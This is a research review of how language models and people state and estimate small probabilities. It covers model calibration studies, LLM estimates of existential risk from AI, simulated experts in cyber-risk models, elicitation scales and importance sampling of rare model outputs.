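Other results from 2026 suggest that the right correction depends on the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found small gains from Platt scaling with Kimi K2.5 but no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study provides little evidence about rare events because its software raised any submitted forecast below 2% to 2%, and used a 5% floor if the model ran out of time. Even the 2% floor is 200 times a risk of 1 in 10,000.

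### Evidence that models are overconfident

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for probabilities on 1,614 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They describe the stated forecasts as overconfident, meaning too close to 0 or 1 for how often the models were right, which is the opposite of hedging. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 10.4 percentage points.

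Both findings could be correct, because whether a forecast is hedged or overconfident depends on the evidence behind it. An answer of 10% is hedged if the model has found the decisive news article, but the same answer may be overconfident if the model has almost no information about the question. Bridgewater's system searched extensively before answering and pooled ten runs, and both steps justify probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

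The finding that models are overconfident does not show that they assign rare events probabilities that are too low. The calibration error covers the whole probability scale, and Dai and colleagues illustrate it with bins 10 points wide, so a large error among forecasts of 80% could hide a small error in either direction among forecasts of 2%.

The evidence of a push towards the extremes is clearer for token probabilities. Dai and colleagues also had some of the models reason about a question and then answer "Yes" or "No", and took the forecast from the probabilities of those two words. For Llama 3.3 70B, these forecasts had a Brier score of 0.265, worse than the 0.157 for its stated forecasts and the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Dai and colleagues suggest that once the model has reasoned towards one answer, it puts nearly all the probability on that word. This method avoids the round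 numbers of stated forecasts, but it can turn a modest leaning into near-certainty.

Dai and colleagues tried Platt scaling as well, in a version that applies to the probability instead of the log-odds:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(Ap + B))

They chose A and B to fit earlier questions. This version can change a stated 0%, but it gives every 0% the same new value. With invented values of A = 3 and B = −3, a stated 0% becomes 4.7% and a stated 1% becomes 4.9%. The correction then creates a new minimum of 4.7%, far above the probability of any rare event.

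On the main test set, the fitted correction improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. It carried over poorly to questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, where it worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251. A correction can also look better than it is on the main test set because 83% of the questions resolved as "No". Almost any change that lowers the forecasts will tend to improve the score, whether or not it makes them better at picking out the unlikely events.

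### Telling models to avoid round numbers

The simplest remedy for rounding is to ask the model not to do it. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* by adding the sentence "Make sure that your predictions do not unnecessarily favour round numbers" to a basic forecasting prompt. It was one of 37 additions, each of which they tested on 100 ForecastBench questions with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two versions of Claude 3.5).

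The forecasts got slightly worse. Their Brier score was 0.011 higher than with the basic prompt in the main analysis and 0.007 higher in a simpler comparison. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of prompts tested.

The experiment could not have detected a benefit from finer numbers, so it does not show that they are useless. Rounding forecasts to the nearest five percentage points typically adds about 0.0002 to a Brier score, while the standard error of the main estimate was about 0.005, some 25 times larger. Giving up round numbers would also, by itself, change the score too little to explain the increase of 0.011. If that increase was real, the sentence must have changed the forecasts in some other way.

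Schoenegger and colleagues also don't report how many round numbers the models gave with and without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the models followed it. Most forecasts were fairly close to 50%. Their average distance from 50% was 13.4 points with the basic prompt and 14.1 points with the instruction added. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how the instruction would affect a forecast near zero.

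The addition with the best average result asked in how many out of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It improved the Brier score by 0.014, which was significant in the simpler analysis but not in the main one. This wording is poorly suited to rare events because a model that answers in whole numbers cannot report a probability between 0 and 1%.

### How many questions it takes to tell 1% from 0.1%

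Suppose a model has given 1% to each of many independent events, and a researcher suspects that the true rate is 0.1%. If none of n events happens, she can reject the 1% rate at the usual 5% level once

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires n to be at least 299. Yuan and colleagues use the same formula for a different purpose. They found no mistakes in 50 groups of computer-generated questions and concluded that the true error rate was probably below 5.8%.

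But 299 questions are not enough for a dependable test. Even if the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 events happens, and the researcher then cannot reject 1%. She can guard against this by designing the test to allow a few events, but she then needs more questions.

| Events allowed | Questions needed to reject 1% | Chance of success if the true rate is 0.1% |
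|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

So she needs about 630 resolved questions, all with a forecast of 1%. Telling 0.1% from 0.01% with the same reliability takes about 6,300.

The next table compares this requirement with the test sets in the studies above. It includes a second set that Alur and colleagues built from 322 prediction markets, with forecasts on five dates for each. The last column uses the number of distinct questions where the study reports it.

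| Test set | Forecasts scored | Distinct questions | Share that would need a 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 100 per model and prompt | 100 | over 100% |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | 498 | not given | over 100% |
| Alur and colleagues, prediction markets | 1,610 | 322 | over 100% |
| *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* | 791 | 355 | over 100% |
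| Yuan and colleagues | 1,587 | fewer than 1,587 | at least 40% |
| Dai and colleagues | 1,614 | not given | at least 39% |

Four of the six sets would be too small even if all their questions had forecasts of 1%. The other two would be large enough only if about two-fifths of their questions had such forecasts. Related questions make the shortage worse, because a single market crash or election can decide many of them at once.

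Overall scores don't help detect such small errors, because they barely change the Brier score. If a tenth of a benchmark's questions had a true rate of 0.1% and a forecast of 1%, correcting all of those forecasts would improve the average score by 0.000008, about an eight-hundredth of the improvement from Platt scaling for the Bridgewater system.

None of these studies gives separate results for forecasts below 5%. Alur and colleagues group forecasts by probability, but their lowest bin runs from 0% to 20%. ForecastBench-Sim comes closest with its results on unlikely events, but those events are simulated.

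Existing benchmarks could still support a cruder test. If models hedge as strongly as a coefficient of √3 implies, events they put at 5% should happen only 0.6% of the time. A researcher with 124 independent forecasts of 5% could reject the 5% rate if no more than two of the events happened. If the true rate were 0.6%, she would have about a 96% chance of rejecting it. The larger test sets may already contain enough of these forecasts. Benchmark developers would only have to publish, for each stated value below 10%, how many forecasts the model made and how many of the events happened.

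## Probabilities stated by language models in assessments of catastrophic risk

Researchers cannot check an estimate of the chance of human extinction against what later happens, as they can with forecasts of elections or swimming records. They still ask language models for such estimates, partly to learn what the models output about AI and partly because human experts are slow and expensive to consult.

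Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Kauk took the question, which set no deadline, word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model had to reply with a probability between 0 and 1, with "as many decimal places as you need". It also gave lower and upper bounds for that probability, with 90% confidence, and named the most likely cause.

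Kauk asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to maximum effort, and averaged the answers. The 3,330 requests cost about $35. The table compares the models' averages at their default settings with the researchers' answers to the same question.

| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
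| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

Averaging five answers makes the models look slightly more alike than they are. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers have a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers' 23.

The usual formula for the standard error gives 4.6/√241, or about 0.3 points, and a 95% interval of roughly 9.6% to 10.8%. That interval describes the average answer of models like these. The risk could be far outside it, because the 241 answers are not independent measurements of the risk, and an error that all the models share does not shrink as more of them answer.

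### Reasoning and the models' bounds

The amount of reasoning had little effect on the estimates. Compared with medium reasoning, the odds were 5% higher with no reasoning and 7% higher at maximum effort, and neither difference was statistically significant. The intervals widened with more reasoning. With no reasoning, the upper bound was 1.5 percentage points lower than at medium reasoning and the lower bound was 0.5 points higher. At maximum effort, the upper bound was 2.7 points higher than at medium reasoning.

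Kauk also gives each of these changes as an odds ratio (OR), and the two figures together show roughly where the bounds were. For a small change Δ in a bound b,

Δ ≈ b(1 − b) × ln(OR)

The upper bound's odds ratio at maximum effort was 1.14, which puts the bound at just under 30%. The lower bound's odds ratio with no reasoning was 1.24, which puts that bound at about 2%. So a typical model's estimate of the risk was 10%, with a 90% interval from about 2% to 30%. This interval leaves very little probability for a risk below 1%, although the middle 90% of the researchers' answers extended down to 0%.

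Kauk describes the widening as mostly toward higher risk, which is true in percentage points but not in log-odds. Between no reasoning and medium reasoning, the lower bound fell from 2.7% to 2.2%, a change of 0.22 in log-odds, while the upper bound moved by only 0.07. Models that reasoned therefore also allowed for smaller risks, which is easy to miss in percentage points because the lower bound fell by only half a point.

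### Why do the models agree on 10%?

The models' agreement would be a reason to take the figure seriously if each estimate were based on good evidence, but the researchers had much of the same evidence and disagreed widely. People learned a great deal about AI between May 2023 and November 2026, when the models were released, yet newer models did not give clearly higher or lower estimates than older ones. The new evidence may have pointed in both directions. Price is the best sign that something about the models themselves affects their estimates. A typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens put the risk at 7.0%, and one costing $16 put it at 13.2%. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk concludes that the results fit the idea that these models have a better grasp of what AI can do, but do not show it.

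Kauk thinks the models more likely reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. He found words such as "survey", "experts" or "forecasters" in 18% of the explanations. This count is crude, since an explanation can mention experts who had no influence on the estimate, or repeat a survey's result without mentioning the survey. Estimates from newer models are also closer together (the standard deviation fell from 5.5 points to 3.4), perhaps because these models share more training text. The models did not simply copy the survey's median of 5% for this question, but another question in that survey had a median of 10%, and a model may blend many published figures.

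Models often favor round numbers that are common in their training text, so a preference for the number 10 could also produce a median of exactly 10.0%. Averages hide how strong this preference is. A model that answers 0.05 twice and 0.1 three times averages 8%, which looks more precise than its answers were. But the models weren't all repeating one number, since nearly half of the variation in single answers came from the same model answering differently between runs. A preference for round numbers may explain why models state 10% instead of 9% or 11%, but not why they state 10% instead of 1%, which is just as round.

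Kauk asked for probabilities from 0 to 1, not percentages, so the percentage format cannot be a simple explanation for the models' estimates. A model could have written 0.0001 as easily as 0.1. Still, a scale from 0 to 1 resembles a percentage scale in most respects, and the public's estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when researchers showed people examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Kauk used a single prompt, so his data cannot show whether models' estimates would also fall.

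The data are therefore evidence against both a floor imposed by the response scale and a fixed habit of answering 10%. They cannot show whether the models' estimates reflect evidence about the risk or just the training text the models share, because most of a model's information about AI comes from text that also contains other people's estimates. The following tests would help distinguish the two.

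| Test | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model without published risk estimates | still about 10% | evidence |
| Train a model without published risk estimates | answers move or scatter | shared training text |
| Ask for the risk as a number out of 1,000 | "10", which is 1% | preference for the number 10 |
| Ask for "1 in X", without examples | far below 10% | response scale |

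Kauk himself suggests the test of withholding published estimates, which is the most expensive because someone would have to train a new model. The two format changes would cost a few dollars each. Kauk has also published the raw answers, so anyone can count how many were exactly 0.1.

### Simulated experts

Unlike a single probability of extinction, a risk model helps people decide which safeguards to build, because it breaks a danger into steps and estimates each one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk as the product of how often attackers try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack causes.

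Experts then estimate how AI changes each factor. They take a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and imagine an AI system that can solve that task but none harder. They estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that system is to break into a company's network. The procedure is a version of the Delphi method, which the research organization RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, the group discusses the reasons, and everyone estimates again.

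Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of attack, so the methodology also uses a language model to simulate experts. The model first analyzes the benchmark task and the skills it requires. In response to a second prompt, it sets out a plausible range, checks for over- or underconfidence, considers what its estimate would mean in practice and then gives a number. The researchers repeat this with five descriptions of imaginary experts, such as someone who tests a company's security by attacking it, and take the arithmetic mean of the answers.

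In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks this way. They used nine human experts and five simulated ones for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock and steal a company's data and demand payment. For the other eight models, they estimated the effect of AI with simulated experts alone. All five simulated experts were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions.

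On probabilities, the simulated experts' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, they were often lower, by up to 70%. Such errors multiply. If the number of groups and the number of attacks per group are both 70% lower, their product is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

of the human figure, or about an eleventh. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were indeed up to more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

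The simulated experts' estimates also varied less from one another. Murray and colleagues point out that this could be real agreement or a lack of diversity among the simulated experts. The estimates sometimes fell when the AI system in the question became more capable, although the prompt stated that it could still do everything the weaker one could.

Narrow ranges can lower an expected loss even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the cyber study calculates the mean from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

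mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely number of criminal groups is 10, but there could be as few as 1 or as many as 40, the mean is 13.5. If a simulated expert narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10, a drop of 26%. In two of the nine models, the estimated risk fell when attackers gained access to current AI, which Murray and colleagues attribute partly to ranges that were too narrow and too symmetric. For a catastrophe, most of the expected harm may come from unlikely extremes, so ranges that leave them out could seriously understate the risk.

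### Does "within 6%" mean percentage points?

The cyber study does not specify whether the 6% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. The 70% gap in quantities must be relative, because a count of criminal groups is not measured in percentage points. This suggests, but does not prove, that the 6% is also relative. The table shows what each reading would allow.

| Human estimate | Within 6% of the estimate | Within 6 percentage points |
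|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56.4% to 63.6% | 54% to 66% |
| 10% | 9.4% to 10.6% | 4% to 16% |
| 1% | 0.94% to 1.06% | 0% to 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% to 0.0106% | 0% to 6.01% |

For a parameter near 1%, a relative gap of 6% would be excellent agreement, but a gap of 6 percentage points could reduce the estimated risk to zero or make it seven times as large.

The ransomware comparison can't show how well simulated experts estimate small probabilities, because it didn't include any. The lowest probability the two panels estimated was the 30% chance that a victim pays. Before any effect of AI, attackers had a 60% chance of getting into the network, 50% of running their software, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading to other computers and 80% of locking the data.

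The two readings have fairly similar consequences for probabilities this large. If the simulated experts' estimates for the five attack steps were all too low by 6% of their value, the combined chance of success would be 27% too low, or 39% too low if they were all off by 6 percentage points. Both errors are small compared with the tenfold gap that the quantities can produce.

### One coarse number in a risk calculation

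The cyber study includes a simple calculation for ransomware without AI. It assumes 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance of success and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

None of these numbers is very small. To see the effect of reporting a small number coarsely, suppose the companies add a safeguard that stops all but 1 in 1,000 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected loss is then about $102,000 a year. A simulated expert estimating how often the safeguard fails might round the answer.

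| Reported chance that the safeguard fails | Successful attacks per year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (true value) | 0.13 | $102,000 |
| 0% | 0 | $0 |
| 1% | 1.3 | $1.02 million |
| 5% | 6.4 | $5.12 million |

With a report of 1%, successful attacks seem to happen more than once a year instead of about once every eight years.

Averaging the answers of five simulated experts may not correct the error, because a single high answer can inflate the mean when the probability is small. If all five give 1%, their agreement makes the figure look reliable.

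Simulating the uncertainty would not correct this error either. Murray and colleagues draw thousands of values for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculate the loss for each draw. If every simulated expert puts the safeguard's failure rate between 0.5% and 2%, nearly all the draws will be several times too high, and the simulation will produce a smooth range of losses around the wrong value.

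A human reviewer might notice a wrong probability. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes a small test of such reviewers, in which the researchers changed three of twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. But an expert can recognize a wrong probability only if he has some idea of the right one, and for a safeguard that has rarely or never failed, he may have no way to tell whether the chance of failure is 1% or 0.1%.

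### Scalable Delphi

The simulated experts in the cyber study did not see one another's answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) restored the discussion among experts in *Scalable Delphi*, where five simulated experts give estimates and reasons, another instance of a model summarizes them without naming anyone, and the experts then revise their estimates.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested single rounds of estimates, without discussion, on questions with known answers. They gave the panel a table of AI agents' success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks with one result missing, and asked for an estimate of that result. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates were much worse when the researchers hid the agents' names, which suggests that the models were drawing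 on prior information about the agents.

This is good evidence for success rates like 20% or 60%, but not for rare events. Two of the three benchmarks have 40 tasks, so an agent's success rate can be 0% or 2.5% but nothing in between. The third has 1,507 tasks, enough to measure rates as low as 0.07%, but an average error of about 5 percentage points would hide any failure to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

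They then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, on how likely criminals would be to develop malware with AI's help, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by 5.0 points on average. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points, so human experts are not a very firm standard. In the ransomware study, the models again came close to the human experts on probabilities but not on quantities. For the most capable AI system, the median estimate of the number of criminal groups was 30 among people, 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. In the third study, on sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

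Discussion can lead a simulated expert to abandon a correct answer, as happened in the ransomware study. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The human experts estimated the ransom when a victim pays, but most of the simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. One of the Claude experts read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000. After reading in the summary that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, it lowered its estimate to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

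The same thing could happen with a rare event. If one simulated expert gives 0.01% and four give 1%, the summary will present 0.01% as the outlier, and the expert who gave that estimate may abandon it even if that expert had the best reasons.

Discussion also makes a panel look more certain. Estimates from simulated experts based on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 afterward. When two different models simulated the same expert, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before discussion and 4.4 afterward. Lorenz and Fritz therefore sensibly recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from disagreement between models. However, even different models can share an error, as the 241 models in Kauk's study did.

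### Cost, speed and repeatability

Simulated experts have strong practical advantages. Lorenz and Fritz note that a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. Their GPT-5.1 version of the ransomware study took 11 minutes and cost $11. For the original study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts to recruit nine, and each participant was asked for 50 estimates per round for a single kind of attack.

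Because language models are inexpensive to query, researchers can update an assessment. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer ice-sheet measurements to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%. Researchers can also remove a piece of evidence or reword a question to see what an estimate depends on, as the ransom example shows. A human panel would rarely meet again for such tests, and its members would remember their first answers.

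Asking a model the same question several times and averaging the answers also reduces random error. In Kauk's study, the reliability of a model's answer rose from 0.54 for a single run to 0.85 for the average of five, on a scale where 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly. Averaging does not remove a floor on the stated probabilities, because the floor recurs in every run.

### Reservations about the risk models

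*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. It reports no consensus on which methods are the best available, even though the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires developers to use them. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. A general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody listed, and a risk model that omits these failures in effect gives them a probability of zero.

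Jackson and colleagues also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from human experts. This weakens the main argument for simulated experts, which is that their probabilities resemble human ones. If people estimate small probabilities poorly, a model that closely imitates them will do just as poorly. For catastrophic risks, experts often disagree about the structure of the scenario as well as the numbers, and better estimates of each step won't resolve the disagreement about structure.

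The published comparisons come from fairly favorable cases, because ransomware attacks are common and their steps have moderate probabilities. The methodology paper is also meant to cover biological weapons and loss of control over AI, where past cases are few or nonexistent and some steps may have very small probabilities. It cites an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Estimates reliable only to within a few percentage points could not show that an AI system met a comparable limit.

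Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. They hope to test their method by publishing predictions before experiments that compare attackers with and without AI assistance. Such experiments could soon show whether a step estimated at 60% succeeds about 60% of the time. But distinguishing a step with a 1% chance of success from one with a 0.1% chance would take hundreds of attempts at that step.

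## Ways to obtain and report finer estimates

When a step in a risk model is too rare to test, its probability has to come from judgment, and the estimate depends partly on how the question is asked. Several methods make it easier to state a probability below 1%, but each introduces its own bias.

### Comparing a risk with known events

An engineer who cannot say whether a failure rate is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 may still know whether the failure is more likely than some familiar event. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested asking forecasters for such comparisons. Ritchie lists some events that could serve, including tomorrow being a given person's birthday (1 in 365) and lightning striking a given American within a year (about 1 in 280,000).

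If the engineer places the failure between these two events, the range of possible probabilities still spans a factor of 767. Three more comparisons, each with an event near the middle of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, would narrow it to a factor of 2.3 without her having to write a decimal.

The method works only if she knows roughly how common the reference events are, and even experts can confuse them. Ritchie's figure is for lightning strikes in one year. *Risk language and dialects*, a paper on communicating health risks, gives the yearly chance of being killed by lightning as less than 1 in 10 million. The extinction survey told its respondents that the chance of death by lightning was 1 in 300,000, presumably over a longer period. A reference event therefore needs a stated period and outcome, or the comparison can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

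The choice of events also affects the answer. Some respondents pick the rarest event on the list, however rare it is. Comparisons with unrelated dangers may not help readers. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (2021) reports on interviews with people in the UK about ways to present their risk of dying from the disease. Seven of eight found a comparison with seasonal flu useful, but five of six thought a comparison with accidental injuries was irrelevant. The groups were very small, but the preference makes sense because someone who knows about flu has some basis for judging another respiratory disease.

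### Logarithmic scales

On Ritchie's Improbability Scale, each additional point means an event is ten times less likely. Rounding a score to one decimal place changes the probability by at most about 12%, whether it is 1 in 10 or 1 in a billion. The scale can express arbitrarily small probabilities, but not zero.

The values for independent events can be added. A birthday tomorrow scores 2.6 and a lightning strike this year scores 5.4, so the chance of both scores 8.0, close to the 8.1 for winning the Powerball lottery jackpot. However, higher numbers mean smaller risks, which some readers will surely get backwards. Ritchie proposed the scale without testing it on the public.

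Tests of other logarithmic scales give mixed results. In the COVID-19 study, 21 of 29 interviewees, including some health professionals, found a logarithmic scale confusing or thought it misrepresented the risks. One complained that it was "not TO scale". But when the researchers randomly assigned people to see a 12% risk on a logarithmic or an ordinary scale, they found no significant difference in how high the risk seemed or how well people felt they understood it. They also showed some people a 0.1% risk but couldn't analyze those answers because of a mistake in the graphic, so the experiment provides no evidence about the small risks for which a logarithmic scale is most useful.

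The magnifier scale combines the two types. It is an ordinary line from 0 to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the part from 0 to 1%, which is marked logarithmically. In its first test, 207 people estimated the chances of six events. Their median estimate for becoming the parent of sextuplets was 1 in 100 on an ordinary scale and 1 in 100,000 on the magnifier scale. People ranked the events about equally consistently on both scales, and less consistently when they filled in "1 in X". The test measured consistency and ease of use, so it does not show that the lower estimates were more accurate.

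In that test, the magnifying glass did not affect estimates for common events such as catching a cold. Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale*, found that the magnifier scale lowered estimates for events above 1% too, including patients' estimates of their own risk of a heart attack or stroke. Their three studies included 790 students and patients. They advise against using the scale for likely events, but that advice is hard to follow if nobody knows in advance whether a risk is above or below 1%. When the students received numerical information about the risks, their answers were the same on either scale, which suggests that the choice of scale affects people most when they know little about the risks.

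Mixing two kinds of scale can also mislead readers about changes in risk. IMI PROTECT's *An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from a European drug safety project, warns that a cut from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 may look the same as a cut from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. Among 1,000 patients, the first cut prevents 90 cases and the second nine.

### Choosing the order of magnitude first

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's proposals, Stan Pinsent suggested asking for a probability in two stages. The forecaster first chooses a range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrows it down. She doesn't need to know the probability of a reference event, such as being struck by lightning.

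Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, tested a follow-up question for small probabilities during research on swine flu. People marked their chance of catching the flu, and of dying from it if they did, on a line from 0 to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then answered 0%, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and what they said they did about the flu.

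So some of the zeros had been small numbers rounded down. The second answers predicted behavior better, which shows that they were closer to what people believed, though those beliefs could still be wrong. The procedure reduces erasure but leaves much of the inflation in place, because a person who thinks the risk is 1 in 10,000 can correct an answer of 0% but never sees the second question after answering 5%. Pinsent's version would avoid this by asking everyone for the order of magnitude, although a long list of tiny options could itself draw people towards low answers.

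### Splitting an event into conditional steps

A rare event often requires several less rare ones. If a disaster needs A, then B, then C, its probability is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A forecaster who estimates three steps at 10%, 5% and 2% can multiply them to get 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, using only whole percentages. Even if rounding to the nearest percent raised each figure by the full half point, the product would be only 56% too high. A direct answer of 1% for a 1-in-10,000 risk would be 100 times too high.

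Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend tree diagrams of this kind for estimating extinction risks, partly because they lead forecasters to very small probabilities more gradually. For quantities such as deaths, they also propose giving the forecaster a probability, say 0.1%, and asking for the number of deaths that has only that chance of occurring. The forecaster then never has to choose a tiny percentage, but still has to understand what 0.1% means. They had not yet tested either idea for this purpose.

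Splitting an event can bias the estimate in either direction. A chain of steps usually lowers it, especially if the forecaster forgets that each step's probability depends on the earlier steps. If a fire makes it much more likely that both the alarm and the sprinklers fail, multiplying their ordinary failure rates gives too small a number. The chain also leaves out any route to disaster that nobody thought of. Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise the estimate, because people often give the parts a higher total probability than the whole. A forecaster might put the chance of a war somewhere in the world at 5%, but give separate regions chances that add up to 9%.

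Such contradictions are useful because a forecaster can spot them without waiting for the event. Pinsent suggested showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who estimates a 1% chance of extinction from any biological cause and a 0.8% chance from natural pandemics has implied that natural pandemics account for 80% of the biological risk, and may want to reconsider.

Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999), in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, needed about a thousand estimates from two cancer specialists for a detailed model. Their first attempts failed, including one that asked the doctors to imagine 100 patients with the same rare combination of features. They then wrote each question as a short description of a patient, next to a scale marked with words and numbers, and collected 150 to 200 estimates an hour. They planned to find which estimates most affected the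 model's conclusions and refine only those.

Starting with rough estimates is a sensible use of an expert's time, but they can hide a rare event. The scale had little room near 0 and 1, and most of the answers were rounded to 5%. The doctors said they did not want to give more extreme answers. In an accident model, the analyst would have to test 0.1% in place of "0%", because multiplying zero by 1.1 or 2 still gives zero.

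### Asking a model many times

Averaging a language model's repeated answers can produce values between the coarse ones it reports. If a model gives 1% in one of a hundred runs and 0% in the others, the average is 0.01%. But nothing ensures that the share of 1% answers reflects the model's credence. If the model consistently rounds a small probability down to 0%, the average will also be 0%, however many runs are included.

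Another approach is to ask a model to predict the outcome several times and use the share of answers that predict the event as its probability. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tried this with language models and hospital patients' records, estimating the risk of death from ten answers. With ten answers, the lowest estimate above zero is 10%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average gap between the estimates and the actual death rates was 0.236. Instructing the model to weigh the evidence for both outcomes reduced the gap to 0.205.

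Repeating the question more often would give a finer grid, but it would not make this a good method for rare events. If a patient has a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, the best prediction is that she will live. A sensible model would predict that every time, so its share of "death" answers would be zero however often the researchers asked.

### Token probabilities after written reasoning

Token probabilities are available to many decimal places, but Dai and colleagues suspected that written reasoning pushes them towards 0 or 1. Jang and colleagues measured this effect in gpt-oss-120b across 3,228 patients. When the model answered directly, the probability of the outcome it predicted ranged from 50% to 100%. When it reasoned first, that probability never fell below 99.98%.

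Every patient's estimated risk of death was therefore either at least 99.98% or at most 0.02%. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, and the next word only had to agree with it. A figure such as 0.01% would thus mostly reflect what the model had just written, even though it would look like a careful estimate of a rare event.

Jang and colleagues trained models to write out the evidence for each outcome separately, then answer without stating a verdict in between. Across five patient datasets, the average calibration error was 82.8% lower than with the strongest competing language-model method. The training required records of many patients' outcomes, and the outcomes studied were deaths and sepsis in hospital, which are far more common than 1 in 10,000. A user without such records could still read the token probabilities before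 the model does any reasoning, but would not know how well they matched real frequencies.

### Counting a model's own rare outputs

If the rare event is something a model might write, researchers can measure its frequency instead of asking anyone to estimate it. The simplest way is to generate many outputs and count those that contain the event. As with forecasting questions, researchers need about 3/p outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one event of probability p, or about 30,000 for a 1-in-10,000 event. One event is not enough to measure the rate well, as the table shows.

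| Outputs | Expected number of events | Chance of at least one | Typical error in the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 5% | about 450% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | nearly 100% | 10% |

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small test can miss. They put 313 test queries to five models and used an automatic judge to identify unwanted answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave an unwanted answer to 1.6% of the queries when it answered each one once, and gave at least one unwanted answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

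Mistakes by the judge matter more as the event gets rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 1,000, it will wrongly flag about ten in 10,000 when only one is unwanted. The measured rate would then be about 11 times too high, so researchers need to check the flagged answers again.

### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of outputs with importance sampling, a standard method in statistics. They take outputs from a modified model that produces the event more often, and then correct for the change. If h(x) is 1 when output x shows the event and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from k outputs is

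(1/k) Σ [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that output under the original model and Q(x) its probability under the modified one.

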